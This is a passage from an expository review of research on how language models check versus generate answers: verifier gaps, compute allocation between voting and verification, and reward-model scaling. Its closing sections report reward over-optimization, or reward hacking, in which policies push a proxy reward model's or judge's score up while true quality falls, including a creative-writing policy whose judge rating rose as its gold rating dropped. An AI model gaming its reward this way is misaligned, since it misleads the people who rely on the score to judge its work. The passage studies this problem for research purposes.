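Song and colleagues measured the gap in seven families of base models, which have had no training as chat assistants. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem and judged each answer once. They tried several methods of judging. One scored each answer by the probability the model gave to the word "Correct". Another had the model write out its reasoning and then give a score from 1 to 10. A third compared answers in pairs in a knockout tournament.

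The relative gap rose with training compute for some methods, mainly those in which the model writes out its reasoning and gives a score. Song and colleagues conjecture that this gap is linear in the logarithm of training compute, with a different slope for each model family. They saw no such trend in the absolute gap. The results below are for Qwen2 on grade-school problems, where each model kept the answers it scored 8 or higher. The last column is calculated from the first two.

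| Parameters | Accuracy | Absolute gap, in points | Relative gap | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% | 1.03 |
| 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% | 1.12 |
| 7B | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% | 1.12 |
| 72B | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% | 1.16 |

The odds are only a rough guide, because the models filtered answers within each problem and the problems differ in difficulty. Still, they suggest that part of the rise in the relative gap comes from better generation, since the relative gap rose by more than a third between 1.5B and 7B while the multiplier stayed the same. A stronger model's remaining mistakes are harder to catch, so the constant multiplier means that verification improved, but only enough to offset the added difficulty.

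The trend is also too irregular for a scaling law. In the Qwen1.5 family, the relative gap at the same threshold fell from 6.9% at 4B to 5.5% at 7B, then rose to 15.0% at 72B. With the "Correct" probability as the score, the 14B model's gap was often negative, so filtering made its answers worse. The trend disappeared in the chat versions of Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5. It held in the chat versions of Llama 2, but there were only three of those.

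Song and colleagues varied the verifier and generator separately and found that the gap grew with the verifier's training compute and shrank with the generator's. If both models grow together, the gap widens or narrows depending on which effect is larger.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) tests this directly by having models of different sizes write summaries and point out flaws in them. People then judged whether the criticism was helpful. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize. People found nothing wrong with fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries but with more than 30% of the best models'. Even so, larger models criticized their own summaries more successfully, so critiquing improved faster than the summaries became harder to critique.

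The researchers did not expect this to be a general law. Results on artificial tasks, such as putting words in alphabetical order, were less clear, and the researchers did not know whether the trend would hold if both models had been trained by reinforcement learning. They also found no sign that the gap between recognizing a poor answer and explaining what was wrong with it was smaller in larger models.

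*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a newer study of models checking their own answers, found no steady relationship between reliability and parameter count. A 7B Qwen model was more reliable than a 1.5B one, but an 8B DeepSeek model was less reliable than the 7B Qwen model. The study covers too few models to rule out a trend within families.

### Sudoku

Sudoku should favor the verifier. To check a finished grid, a model only has to look for repeated numbers in each row, column and block, while solving the puzzle may require search. Song and colleagues tested this with 288 puzzles on a 4-by-4 grid. For Qwen2, the results were:

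| Parameters | Accuracy | Absolute gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| 1.5B | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7B | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72B | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Filtering nearly tripled the 72B model's accuracy, to 25.8%, but did not help the smaller models. It also raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B from 1.7% to 7.2% and of Qwen1.5 72B from 2.0% to 3.3%. Size alone did not guarantee a gain, since filtering slightly lowered the accuracy of Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B.

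The ability to check a puzzle can appear only in larger models, even when the check is simple. The 7B Qwen2 model had some success filtering its solutions to word problems, which seem harder to check than a small sudoku. Song and colleagues suggest that models see many examples of checked mathematics in training but few of checked sudoku grids. They thought of this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it.

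Low accuracy also limits what these puzzles can show about small models. If a model almost never writes a correct grid, even a perfect verifier has few correct grids to select, and the measured gap will be close to zero.

### Facts

Song and colleagues found almost no gap on 3,610 trivia questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Qwen2's accuracy rose from 6.5% at 0.5B to 41.5% at 72B, but filtering never added as much as one percentage point. Their explanation is that a model either learned the fact in training or did not, and reading a proposed answer gives it no new evidence.

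Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, reached a different conclusion by controlling what the models had learned. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and wrote ten sentences stating each one. They trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences. After each pass through the data, they asked each model to supply the missing fact and to accept or reject a proposed one.

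In every model, verification improved before generation. At one stage, models could verify facts well above chance while almost never producing them. With more training, generation usually caught up, and it did so sooner in the larger models. The 3.8B version of Phi-4 still verified facts better than it produced them at the end of training. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so it didn't show when the gap between verification and generation opened or closed.

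Whether verification or generation improves faster can therefore change during training. Verification improves faster at first, and generation does once verification is close to its limit. Two studies of different stages could correctly report opposite trends.

Davidson and colleagues found similar stages in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash when they asked the models about stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models did best on index prices, which many sources publish, and worst on lottery numbers, which few people discuss. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

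The raw scores of 84% on verification and 50% on generation exaggerate the difference, because guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50% on verification and almost 0% on generation. If chance is set to 0 and a perfect score to 1, verification still leads, but by 0.68 to 0.50.

The smaller versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 had wider gaps between verification and generation than the larger ones. So extra size seems to help models generate facts more than it helps them verify facts, at least in models that already verify well. Higher reasoning effort did not close the gap.

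When a model verifies facts better than it generates them, this can also be a sign of outdated knowledge. When the researchers trained their open models on new versions of the invented facts, the models began to produce the new answers but still accepted the old ones. When they trained the models on unrelated facts instead, generation collapsed while verification declined more slowly, which reopened the gap.

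### Why the two studies disagree about facts

Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models in *Mind the Gap* had seen the trivia often enough for the gap to close. That can't be the whole explanation, since even the largest Qwen2 model got more than half of the questions wrong.

The two studies also measure different things. Davidson and colleagues compare how accurately a model verifies supplied answers with how accurately it produces answers. Song and colleagues measure the gain from filtering a model's own answers. Filtering can produce a gain only when the model gives both right and wrong answers to the same question.

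In the basketball example, an accuracy of 50% could mean that GPT-5.4 gets each game right on half of its attempts. If it judged its own answers as well as it judged the supplied ones, filtering would raise its accuracy to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.06), or 87%. But 50% could also mean that it always gets half of the games right and always gets the others wrong. Filtering wouldn't help then, because its answers to any one game would be either all right or all wrong. The first definition gives the same gap in both cases.

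Trivia is probably closer to the second case than word problems are. A model that doesn't know a date may never produce the right one in 128 attempts, even if it would recognize it. It is also likely to find its own wrong answers more plausible than wrong answers from elsewhere. In addition, Song and colleagues tested base models that judged trivia without reasoning, while Davidson and colleagues tested chat models that reasoned first. To separate these explanations, someone would need to apply both definitions to the same models and questions.

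### Frontier mathematics

Pandit and colleagues compared solving and checking on the olympiad problems in *Hard2Verify*. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged every step of their own solutions. On all but a few problems, the share of steps a model judged accurately was higher than the share it had written correctly. The researchers conclude that verifiers may not have to be as strong as the best generators.

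This evidence is weaker than it appears. If a model accepts every step it wrote, the share of steps it judges correctly equals the share it wrote correctly. To do better, it only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones. If 20% of a solution's steps are correct, a model that rejects everything judges 80% of them correctly. The graders also marked as wrong any step that depended on an earlier mistake, so a verifier that finds the first error can often guess the labels of the steps that follow.

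Balanced accuracy removes this advantage. Across all three generators' solutions, GPT-5 scored 86.5% on individual steps, Gemini 83.4% and Claude 70.6%. These scores show real skill at checking, but they can't be compared directly with solving scores, because guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50% and a solving score close to zero.

The benchmark also gives some reason to doubt that weak models can check strong ones. The verifiers ranked roughly in order of their ability to solve hard mathematics, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a verifier may need some minimum solving ability. Accuracy on individual steps did not rise steadily with model size. Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters had balanced accuracies of 65.3%, 65.5% and 64.0%, while the 235B version scored 72.6%.

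Checking these proofs also took sustained reasoning. Raising GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning effort from low to high increased the harmonic mean of its true positive and true negative rates from 59.7 to 70.9. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 low-effort judgments did not meaningfully improve the score.

### Is checking inherently easier?

The usual argument that checking a solution is easier than finding one comes from computational complexity theory. For many problems, including sudoku on grids of any size, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but no one knows a method that always finds one quickly. If checking is also easier for language models, a verifier should be able to supervise a generator that is better than it is at solving problems.

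The argument depends on the answer containing enough information to check. A finished sudoku grid and a fully detailed proof both do, but a trivia answer, such as the name of a city, contains no evidence that it is correct. Many real solutions fall in between. When a proof skips a step, the verifier has to supply the missing argument, which can be as hard as finding it in the first place.

Complexity theory also describes how much work an exact procedure needs as problems get larger. It does not predict whether a language model will carry out the procedure correctly. The small Qwen2 models only had to check a 4-by-4 grid for repeated numbers, but still could not improve their own answers.

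Verifiers don't necessarily improve faster than generators, even where checking is easier. The easier skill can reach its limit sooner, and the harder one then catches up, as happened with the invented facts. A verifier may therefore be ahead of its generator at every size while its lead shrinks. A small verifier that is good enough for today's generator may also be too weak for the next one. Song and colleagues found that a smaller model checking a larger one did not always produce a positive gap, so the verifier sometimes has to grow to remain useful.

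## With a fixed compute budget, is it better to generate more or to verify more?

With a small compute budget, it is usually better to generate more answers and take a majority vote than to have a language model check each one. Verification tends to be better at larger budgets, once extra votes have stopped helping, and it overtakes voting at a smaller budget when the verifier is accurate or uses little compute. Studies differ on the budget at which this happens, partly because they count the compute used for verification differently.

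### Counting the cost

The compute a language model uses is roughly proportional to its parameters multiplied by the tokens it processes. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) gives an example in which a 70B generator writes 1,000 tokens per answer and a 7B judge writes 3,000 tokens about each one. For eight answers, the cost is

8 × (70 billion × 1,000 + 7 billion × 3,000) = 7.28 × 10^14.

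The paper's total is a thousand times too high, but the method is sound. The judge produces three times as much text as the generator but uses only 23% of the compute. Without the judge, the same compute would produce about ten answers instead of eight. If the model sizes were swapped, the 70B judge would use 97% of the compute, and the compute needed for eight judged answers could produce 248 unjudged ones.

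This example counts only the tokens that the models write, a method that would miss nearly all the work of a scalar reward model.

Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, splits the accuracy of the final answer into two factors:

accuracy = coverage × selection accuracy.

Generating more candidate answers raises coverage, which is the probability that at least one of them is correct. Better verification raises selection accuracy, which is the probability that the verifier picks a correct candidate when there is one.

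Emadi's invented example has a compute budget of 12 units. Generating a candidate takes one unit, and each candidate has a 20% chance of being correct. One verifier uses 0.1 units per candidate, and a stronger one uses 0.8.

| | Cheap verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates within the budget | 10 | 6 |
| Coverage | 89.3% | 73.8% |
| Selection accuracy | 65% | 95% |
| Final accuracy | 58.0% | 70.1% |

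The strong verifier is the better choice here, but this depends on how much compute it uses per candidate. If it used three units, the budget would allow just three candidates, and final accuracy would fall to 46%.

### More votes or more checks?

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared two ways of spending the same compute. The first spends all of it on solutions and takes the most common answer. The second has the same model check each solution several times and keeps the one with the highest average score. If a check takes λ times as many tokens as a solution, then S solutions with V checks each cost

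C = S·(1 + λV).

For a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the researchers fine-tuned to verify solutions, λ was 2, meaning each check took twice as much compute as generating a solution. Generating one solution and checking it 32 times therefore took as much compute as generating 65 solutions without checking them.

Earlier studies compared the two methods at equal numbers of solutions, which makes verification look efficient. With 32 checks per solution, the Llama model matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions, but by the formula above, this took about 16 times as much compute. Across all the combinations of S and V tested, verification needed 8 times as much compute to match voting. The table gives the results for other models and tests. MATH is a set of high-school competition problems.

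| Generator and verifier | Test | Compute to match voting | Gain at higher compute | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | MATH | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 2024 AIME | 16 times | nearly 100% | 256 times |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | MATH | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | MATH | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
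| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | GPQA | – | 2.5% | 256 times |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | 2025 AIME | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |

Verifying more eventually beat generating more in every case, but most of the gains were small for the compute they required. Some are also uncertain. The GPQA test had only 64 questions, so a 2.5% gain there is one or two questions.

Voting lost its lead because it stopped improving, at about 128 solutions for the 8B Llama model on MATH. More votes don't help when the most common answer is wrong, but a verifier can still pick out a correct answer that appears only a few times. This would explain why verification helped most on the hardest MATH problems, where it beat voting by up to 30%.

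The budget at which verification overtakes voting depends heavily on the verifier. The fine-tuned 8B model reached the same accuracy as a prompted one with up to 16 times less compute. Verifiers that score an answer without writing anything use even less, and Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that small ones, combined with majority voting, could match or beat generative verifiers at the same budget. A user can therefore combine voting with low-compute verification instead of choosing between them.

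### A fitted rule for dividing the budget

Singhi and colleagues also fitted power laws for the best number of solutions and the best number of checks per solution as the budget C grows. The last two columns show what the fits imply for a budget 100 times as large.

| Model | Solutions | Checks per solution | Solutions, 100 times the budget | Checks per solution, 100 times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
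| Llama 3.1 8B | C^0.57 | C^0.39 | 14 times | 6 times |
| Qwen2.5 7B | C^0.75 | C^0.32 | 32 times | 4 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | C^0.69 | C^0.43 | 24 times | 7 times |

In all three fits, the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks. A user with more compute should increase both but put more of the increase into generation.

When checks make up most of the cost, C is roughly proportional to S times V, so the two exponents have to add up to about 1. In the three fits, they add up to 0.96, 1.07 and 1.12. Each fit therefore gives little more than one independent number, and that number varies a lot between models. The researchers fitted all three on the same 128 MATH problems, with at most 128 solutions and 128 checks per solution, and did not test the rule on larger budgets.

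### Eight answers checked carefully or 64 scored quickly

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* compares reasoning models with reward models instead of with majority voting. The reasoning models chose among eight answers, and the reward models, which generate no text, chose among up to 64. The table shows accuracy averaged over three generators and seven benchmarks, which are mostly in mathematics but also cover programming and science. A single answer was right 38.2% of the time.

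| Verifier | Best of 8 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork scalar reward model, 27B | 44.8 | 45.4 |
| Qwen process reward model, 7B | 45.8 | 48.7 |
| Qwen process reward model, 72B | 48.2 | 50.6 |
| Reasoning model, 7B, checks the whole answer | 48.7 | – |
| Reasoning model, 7B, also checks each step | 50.1 | – |
| Reasoning model, 32B, checks the whole answer | 51.1 | – |
| Reasoning model, 32B, also checks each step | 52.0 | – |

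The paper reports an advantage of 4.30% to 6.63% for the reasoning models. However, the best reasoning model beat the best reward model by only 1.4 points, though it did so with an eighth as many answers.

The compute comparison is less clear for the verifiers that check each step. A separate 72B model first copied out each answer with markers between the steps, and the paper's compute formula doesn't count this. If the generator has 7 billion parameters, copying out an answer takes about ten times as much compute as writing it did. The 32B model that checked only whole answers didn't need this copying, and it still beat every reward model.

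The paper also uses *ProcessBench* to compare ways of using compute for verification alone. A 7B reasoning model scored 54.5 with one check of the whole solution and 60.9 with a majority vote over eight checks. Checking each step separately scored 64.8 with about as much compute as the eight votes, since the solutions averaged 7.6 steps. Combining the two methods scored 73.7 but took about 60 checks per solution. A 7B process reward model scored 73.5 without generating any reasoning, so on mathematics, specialized training can replace a lot of test-time compute.

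Generating more answers can lower accuracy if the verifier is poor. An 8B process reward model from the RLHFlow project reached 40.2% accuracy when it chose between two answers but only 35.5% when it chose among 64, which is worse than taking a single answer without a verifier.

### Why results at low compute may not predict results at high compute

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, show how a verifier's errors determine what extra answers can achieve. They begin with rejection sampling, in which the generator keeps writing answers until one scores above a threshold. Its accuracy follows the same formula as filtering a batch of answers, a·T/(a·T + (1 − a)·F), where a is the generator's accuracy on the question and T and F are the shares of correct and wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The cost is

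average number of answers written = 1/(a·T + (1 − a)·F).

A stricter threshold lowers both T and F, so the generator has to write more answers before the verifier accepts one. The *ROC curve* plots T against F for every possible threshold. Lenient thresholds, which need little compute, are at the top right, where the verifier accepts nearly everything, and strict ones are near the origin, where it accepts only the highest-scoring answers.

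Accuracy at very high compute depends only on the curve's slope at the origin. If the slope is m, accuracy approaches

a·m/(a·m + 1 − a).

Here m measures how much more likely a correct answer is to get a top score than a wrong one is. Best-of-N approaches the same limit. Rejection sampling reaches a given accuracy with less compute on average, but it is harder to run in parallel, and users can't fix the number of answers in advance.

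Two hypothetical verifiers check answers from a generator that is right 30% of the time. Their ROC curves are identical at every threshold that accepts at least 20% of wrong answers. At stricter thresholds the curves differ, with a slope at the origin of 4 for verifier A and 12 for verifier B.

| Average number of answers written | Accuracy with A | Accuracy with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30% | 30% |
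| 1.4 | 39% | 39% |
| 2.6 | 63% | 63% |
| 4.7 | 63% | 84% |
| 100 | 63% | 84% |

A and B are indistinguishable in accuracy up to 2.6 answers. Beyond that, A stops improving, while B gains another 20 points.

Dorner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If accuracy is still rising at some budget, you can't tell from the results so far whether it will stop improving there or eventually reach 100%. This is true even if a higher verifier score always means that an answer is more likely to be correct. Without that condition, accuracy could also fall to zero, so a decline like the one with the RLHFlow model is possible.

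The proof shows that verifiers can differ this much, but not how often real ones do. The formulas also apply to one question at a time, while a benchmark score averages over many questions with different curves. The researchers did observe the effect on one GSM8K question, where two verifiers gave similar accuracy with few answers from a 1.7B Qwen3 model but very different accuracy with many.

A developer could avoid extrapolating by measuring the ROC curve on labeled answers. But the part near the origin would be hard to measure because it depends on wrong answers with very high scores, and a small sample may contain hardly any.

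### Smaller gains with stronger generators

Verification also helps less when the generator is already strong. *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (Romano, Schwarz and Giofrè, 2025) tested three Llama generators on five sets of multiple-choice legal questions. It compared a majority vote over 16 answers with best-of-16 and with a tree search in which a verifier guides the generator step by step. The table shows the average improvement over the majority vote, in percent.

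| Method and verifier | 3B generator | 8B generator | 70B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16, 8B process reward model | +2.94 | +0.16 | +1.56 |
| Best-of-16, 70B legal reward model | +4.46 | +2.22 | +1.20 |
| Tree search, 72B process reward model | +4.00 | +2.00 | −0.06 |

The gains from the two large verifiers shrank steadily as the generator grew, but those from the 8B verifier did not. The 70B legal reward model did better than an 8B version trained on the same data, and the 8B version was hardly better than general-purpose reward models.

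With the 70B generator, the legal reward model's entire average gain came from one benchmark, with 32 options per question. Best-of-16 beat voting by 10.2% there but averaged about 1% worse than voting on the other four. Romano and colleagues suggest that voting struggles when there are many possible answers. The questions' difficulty could also explain the result, since the generator got only about 20% of them right and its most common answer was therefore usually wrong. That would fit the results on MATH, where verification helped most on hard problems.

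The study describes its comparisons as matched in compute because every method uses 16 answers. It treats the verifier's compute as minor because it assumes the generator reprocesses all the earlier text for each new token. In practice, generators usually store their intermediate results, which avoids most of that work. A 70B verifier then uses about 23 times as much compute to read an answer as a 3B generator uses to write it. The compute used for 16 verified answers from the 3B generator could instead produce about 390 unverified ones, or 16 answers from the 70B generator. The largest gains in the table therefore come from the comparisons where the methods' compute differs most.

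Similar accounting problems arise when a closed model checks a small open model's answers. When Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to close most of the gap between Gemma 2 9B and 27B, the smaller generator needed only a third of the compute for generation, but GPT-4o still had to check 64 answers to each problem. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so users can't calculate how much compute they would save overall. Counting only the GPT-4o tokens they pay for would not solve this, because it leaves out Gemma's compute.

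### When a scaling result justifies moving compute

Emadi sets three conditions that a published result should meet before a developer acts on it. The result should measure the accuracy of the answer the user receives, not the chance that one of many candidates is right. The system should have used only information available in deployment, which rules out an answer key. The comparison should include all the costs the developer will pay.

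Emadi applies these conditions to a 2025 study by Snell and colleagues, who chose a search method for each mathematics problem according to its difficulty. This matched the accuracy of best-of-N with up to four times less compute. The study meets the first condition because it measured the accuracy of the final answer. One version also meets the second, because it estimated difficulty with a trained verifier instead of the answer key. But both versions needed 2,048 sample answers per problem to estimate difficulty, and the study did not count the compute this took. The largest search budget was 256 answers. Cutting that to 64 would save 192 answers, less than a tenth of the number used to estimate difficulty.

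Leaving out some of the compute doesn't always change the conclusion. The system that appears to use less still does unless its uncounted compute exceeds the other system's by more than the measured difference. Singhi and colleagues, for example, left out the compute used to train their verifiers. To train the 8B Llama verifier, they had GPT-4o write about 120,000 checks of sample solutions. At their largest setting, with 128 solutions and 128 checks of each, the trained verifier wrote 16,384 checks per problem, so seven problems would take about as many checks as the training did. A GPT-4o check probably takes much more compute than one from an 8B model, but a developer with many thousands of problems could still save enough compute to make up for the training.

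The right budget also depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Suppose a generator is right 20% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the system returns the first answer the verifier accepts, that answer is right 82% of the time, regardless of how many attempts are allowed. With more attempts, the system returns an answer more often, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer does 5 units of harm, each extra attempt adds 0.18 of expected benefit and 0.20 of expected harm. The developer should then not allow more attempts, even though the share of problems solved would keep rising.

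## Does a larger or more accurate reward model train a better policy?

A larger reward model usually trains a better policy, but a more accurate one may not. Accuracy is measured on a fixed set of answers, whereas during training the policy's answers keep shifting towards whatever scores highly, including answers the reward model scores highly by mistake.

### When the score rises and quality falls

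In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give an example in which a language model answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" many times, and a small reward model picked the answer it scored highest. It picked "A sponge", which is right, from 10 attempts, but an answer about a tornado from 100. The small reward model's score for the chosen answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while a much larger reward model's score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

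*Over-optimization*, often called reward hacking, occurs when the score used for training or selection keeps rising after the quality of the answers has started to fall. Results on a single riddle are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

The researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold evaluator because human ratings would have been too expensive for measuring these curves. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 90,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning.

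They measured how far each method had moved the policy by its *KL divergence* from the starting policy, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-N, this is log N − (N − 1)/N. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score, counted from the starting policy's score, is

R = d·(α − β·d) for best-of-N, and

R = d·(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning.

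The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimization lowers it. The researchers chose the first formula using data with N up to 1,000, and its predictions held when they checked it with N up to 60,000. The second formula fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models have a smaller β under both methods. For best-of-N, α also changes smoothly with size, and both coefficients roughly follow the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fits every size.

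The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). The table shows both values for two hypothetical reward models with α = 0.8, a smaller one with β = 0.20 and a larger one with β = 0.16.

| N | d | Gold score, smaller model | Gold score, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 1,407 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
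| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 | 0.93 |

Cutting β by a fifth raises the peak by a quarter, and reaching that peak takes nearly ten times as many answers. By N = 60,000, the smaller reward model has lost a third of its gain, while the larger one has lost only 7%. A user who had only the proxy's score would see it rise throughout and couldn't tell where to stop.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β·d. Since α doesn't change with reward model size, a larger reward model helps only because its β is smaller, which makes the peak later and higher. Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, so d can't be used to compare how much the two methods have over-optimized. A penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard, had only the same effect as stopping training early.

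Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same test loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and training data. They found weak evidence for this. If this were true in general, developers could choose a reward model by its test loss alone.

### How much the comparisons can buy

The 2022 study also varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. There was almost no benefit below about 2,000, and more data helped after that, but the researchers found no clean formula for how α and β depend on it. Aouad and colleagues supplied one in September 2026. They proved that the average gain in gold score cannot exceed

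σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence allowed, σ is the standard deviation of the answers' gold scores, and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt.

The square root and the logarithm appear because the best of n draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about √(2·log n) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. About 2pM of these suit the prompt, and the data cannot help choose among more than that. A KL divergence of K sets a similar limit of √(2K), which matches the early rise in the 2022 curves.

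A developer should therefore let K grow with the logarithm of M. For best-of-N, where K is about log N − 1, N should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. A smaller N wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimization.

A 70B gold evaluator labeled up to 300,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained scalar reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies, using M of these comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then used each proxy for best-of-N with N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score it reached. For the 0.6B proxy, a linear fit of these peaks against √(log M) had an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M.

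So the new law replaces a separate pair of fitted coefficients for each dataset size with one very flat curve. Increasing the number of comparisons M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by 40%. Another doubling would add less than 3%.

For the 0.6B proxy, a line in log M fit almost as well as the square-root law, with an R² of 0.990, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, statistical tests favored the square root. The proof also assumes that comparisons provide no information about answers outside the dataset, whereas a real reward model generalizes to new answers. The formula has no term for the reward model's size. The researchers did not train a policy. They imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting a fixed set of answers, and they located each peak with the gold evaluator, which a developer would not normally have.

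### Judges for creative writing

In an October 2026 study, Raychev and colleagues trained policies and varied the size of both the judge and the policy. Their gold evaluator was a 32B Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict readers' votes. They used its verdicts on other pairs as labels for judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

The study trained two kinds of judge at each size. The answer-only judges output just a letter, A or B, and learned by imitating the gold evaluator's verdicts. The reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict and learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict.

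The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and were trained with online direct preference optimization. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for the same prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and training made the preferred story more likely. Every ten steps, the researchers saved new stories. The gold evaluator compared these stories, and the researchers used the results to calculate an Elo rating for each stage of training. A 100-point Elo lead means winning 64% of comparisons.

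The reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often at every size, as reasoning judges often do on static tests. The answer-only judges nevertheless trained the better policy in seven of eight settings:

| Policy | Judge | Answer-only lead at peak, Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
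| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead was 126 points, which means winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero. The intervals account for chance in the recorded comparisons but not for variation between training runs.

The 4B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge clearly over-optimized. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. By then, a policy trained with an untrained reasoning judge had a higher gold rating, 542. Between their peak and the end of training, policies lost an average of 130 points with reasoning judges and 60 with answer-only judges.

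Accuracy was a poor predictor of policy quality even among versions of one judge. The researchers saved the 4B reasoning judge at seven stages of its training, as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the final one.

One possible reason is that some mistakes do more harm than others. A wrong verdict moves the policy in the wrong direction, by an amount that depends on the pair of stories. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore train very different policies if they err on different pairs. Raychev and colleagues derived this from the training loss, but they did not measure which judge's mistakes did more damage.

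### Elo per doubling

A judge's size predicted the quality of the trained policy better than its accuracy did. For a 4B policy trained with answer-only judges, the five highest gold ratings averaged 1,467 with the 4B judge, 1,513 with the 8B judge and 1,630 with the 14B judge, so the gains continued even when the judge was larger than the policy. Reasoning judges improved less steadily, and the average fell from 1,488 with the 8B judge to 1,437 with the 14B judge.

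The researchers' log-linear formula for these ratings has separate slopes for policy size and judge size, and for each kind of judge:

| Judge | Elo gained per doubling of the policy | Elo gained per doubling of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 176 | 136 |
| Reasoning | 119 | 116 |

A gain of 136 points means that the new policy would win 69% of comparisons with the old one. But 136 is an average gain per doubling, and the gains were uneven. Going from the 4B to the 8B answer-only judge added only 46 points, and the gain between 4B and 14B averaged about 90 points per doubling. Steeper gains among the smaller judges therefore probably raised the fitted average a lot, and it could overestimate what a judge larger than 14B would add.

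The best way to divide parameters between policy and judge depended on the kind of judge. With answer-only judges, an 8B policy and a 4B judge scored 1,645, compared with 1,513 for a 4B policy and an 8B judge. With reasoning judges, the pairing with the larger judge did better, scoring 1,488 compared with 1,402.

Larger policies also peaked sooner with the 4B reasoning judge. The 8B policy peaked around step 130 and the 4B policy around step 320, while the two smaller ones were still near their best at the end of training. Gao and colleagues, however, found that their 6B policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as their 1.2B one, though they tried only those two sizes.

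### How far the creative-writing results can be trusted

The formula has not been tested on new sizes. It also has six coefficients fitted to only 16 runs, one per setting, so its high R² is less impressive than it sounds. The gold evaluator both picked the five best stages of each run and supplied their ratings, which favors runs that were rated too high by chance.

The comparison between the two kinds of judge does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because they were trained by different methods. A reasoning judge trained by imitation might have ranked differently.

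The gold evaluator is an answer-only Qwen3 model, from the same family as all the judges and policies. If answer-only training leads models to prefer similar stories, the answer-only judges could have won because they shared the evaluator's preferences, not because they rewarded better stories. The researchers raise a version of this possibility and say they cannot settle it with their data.

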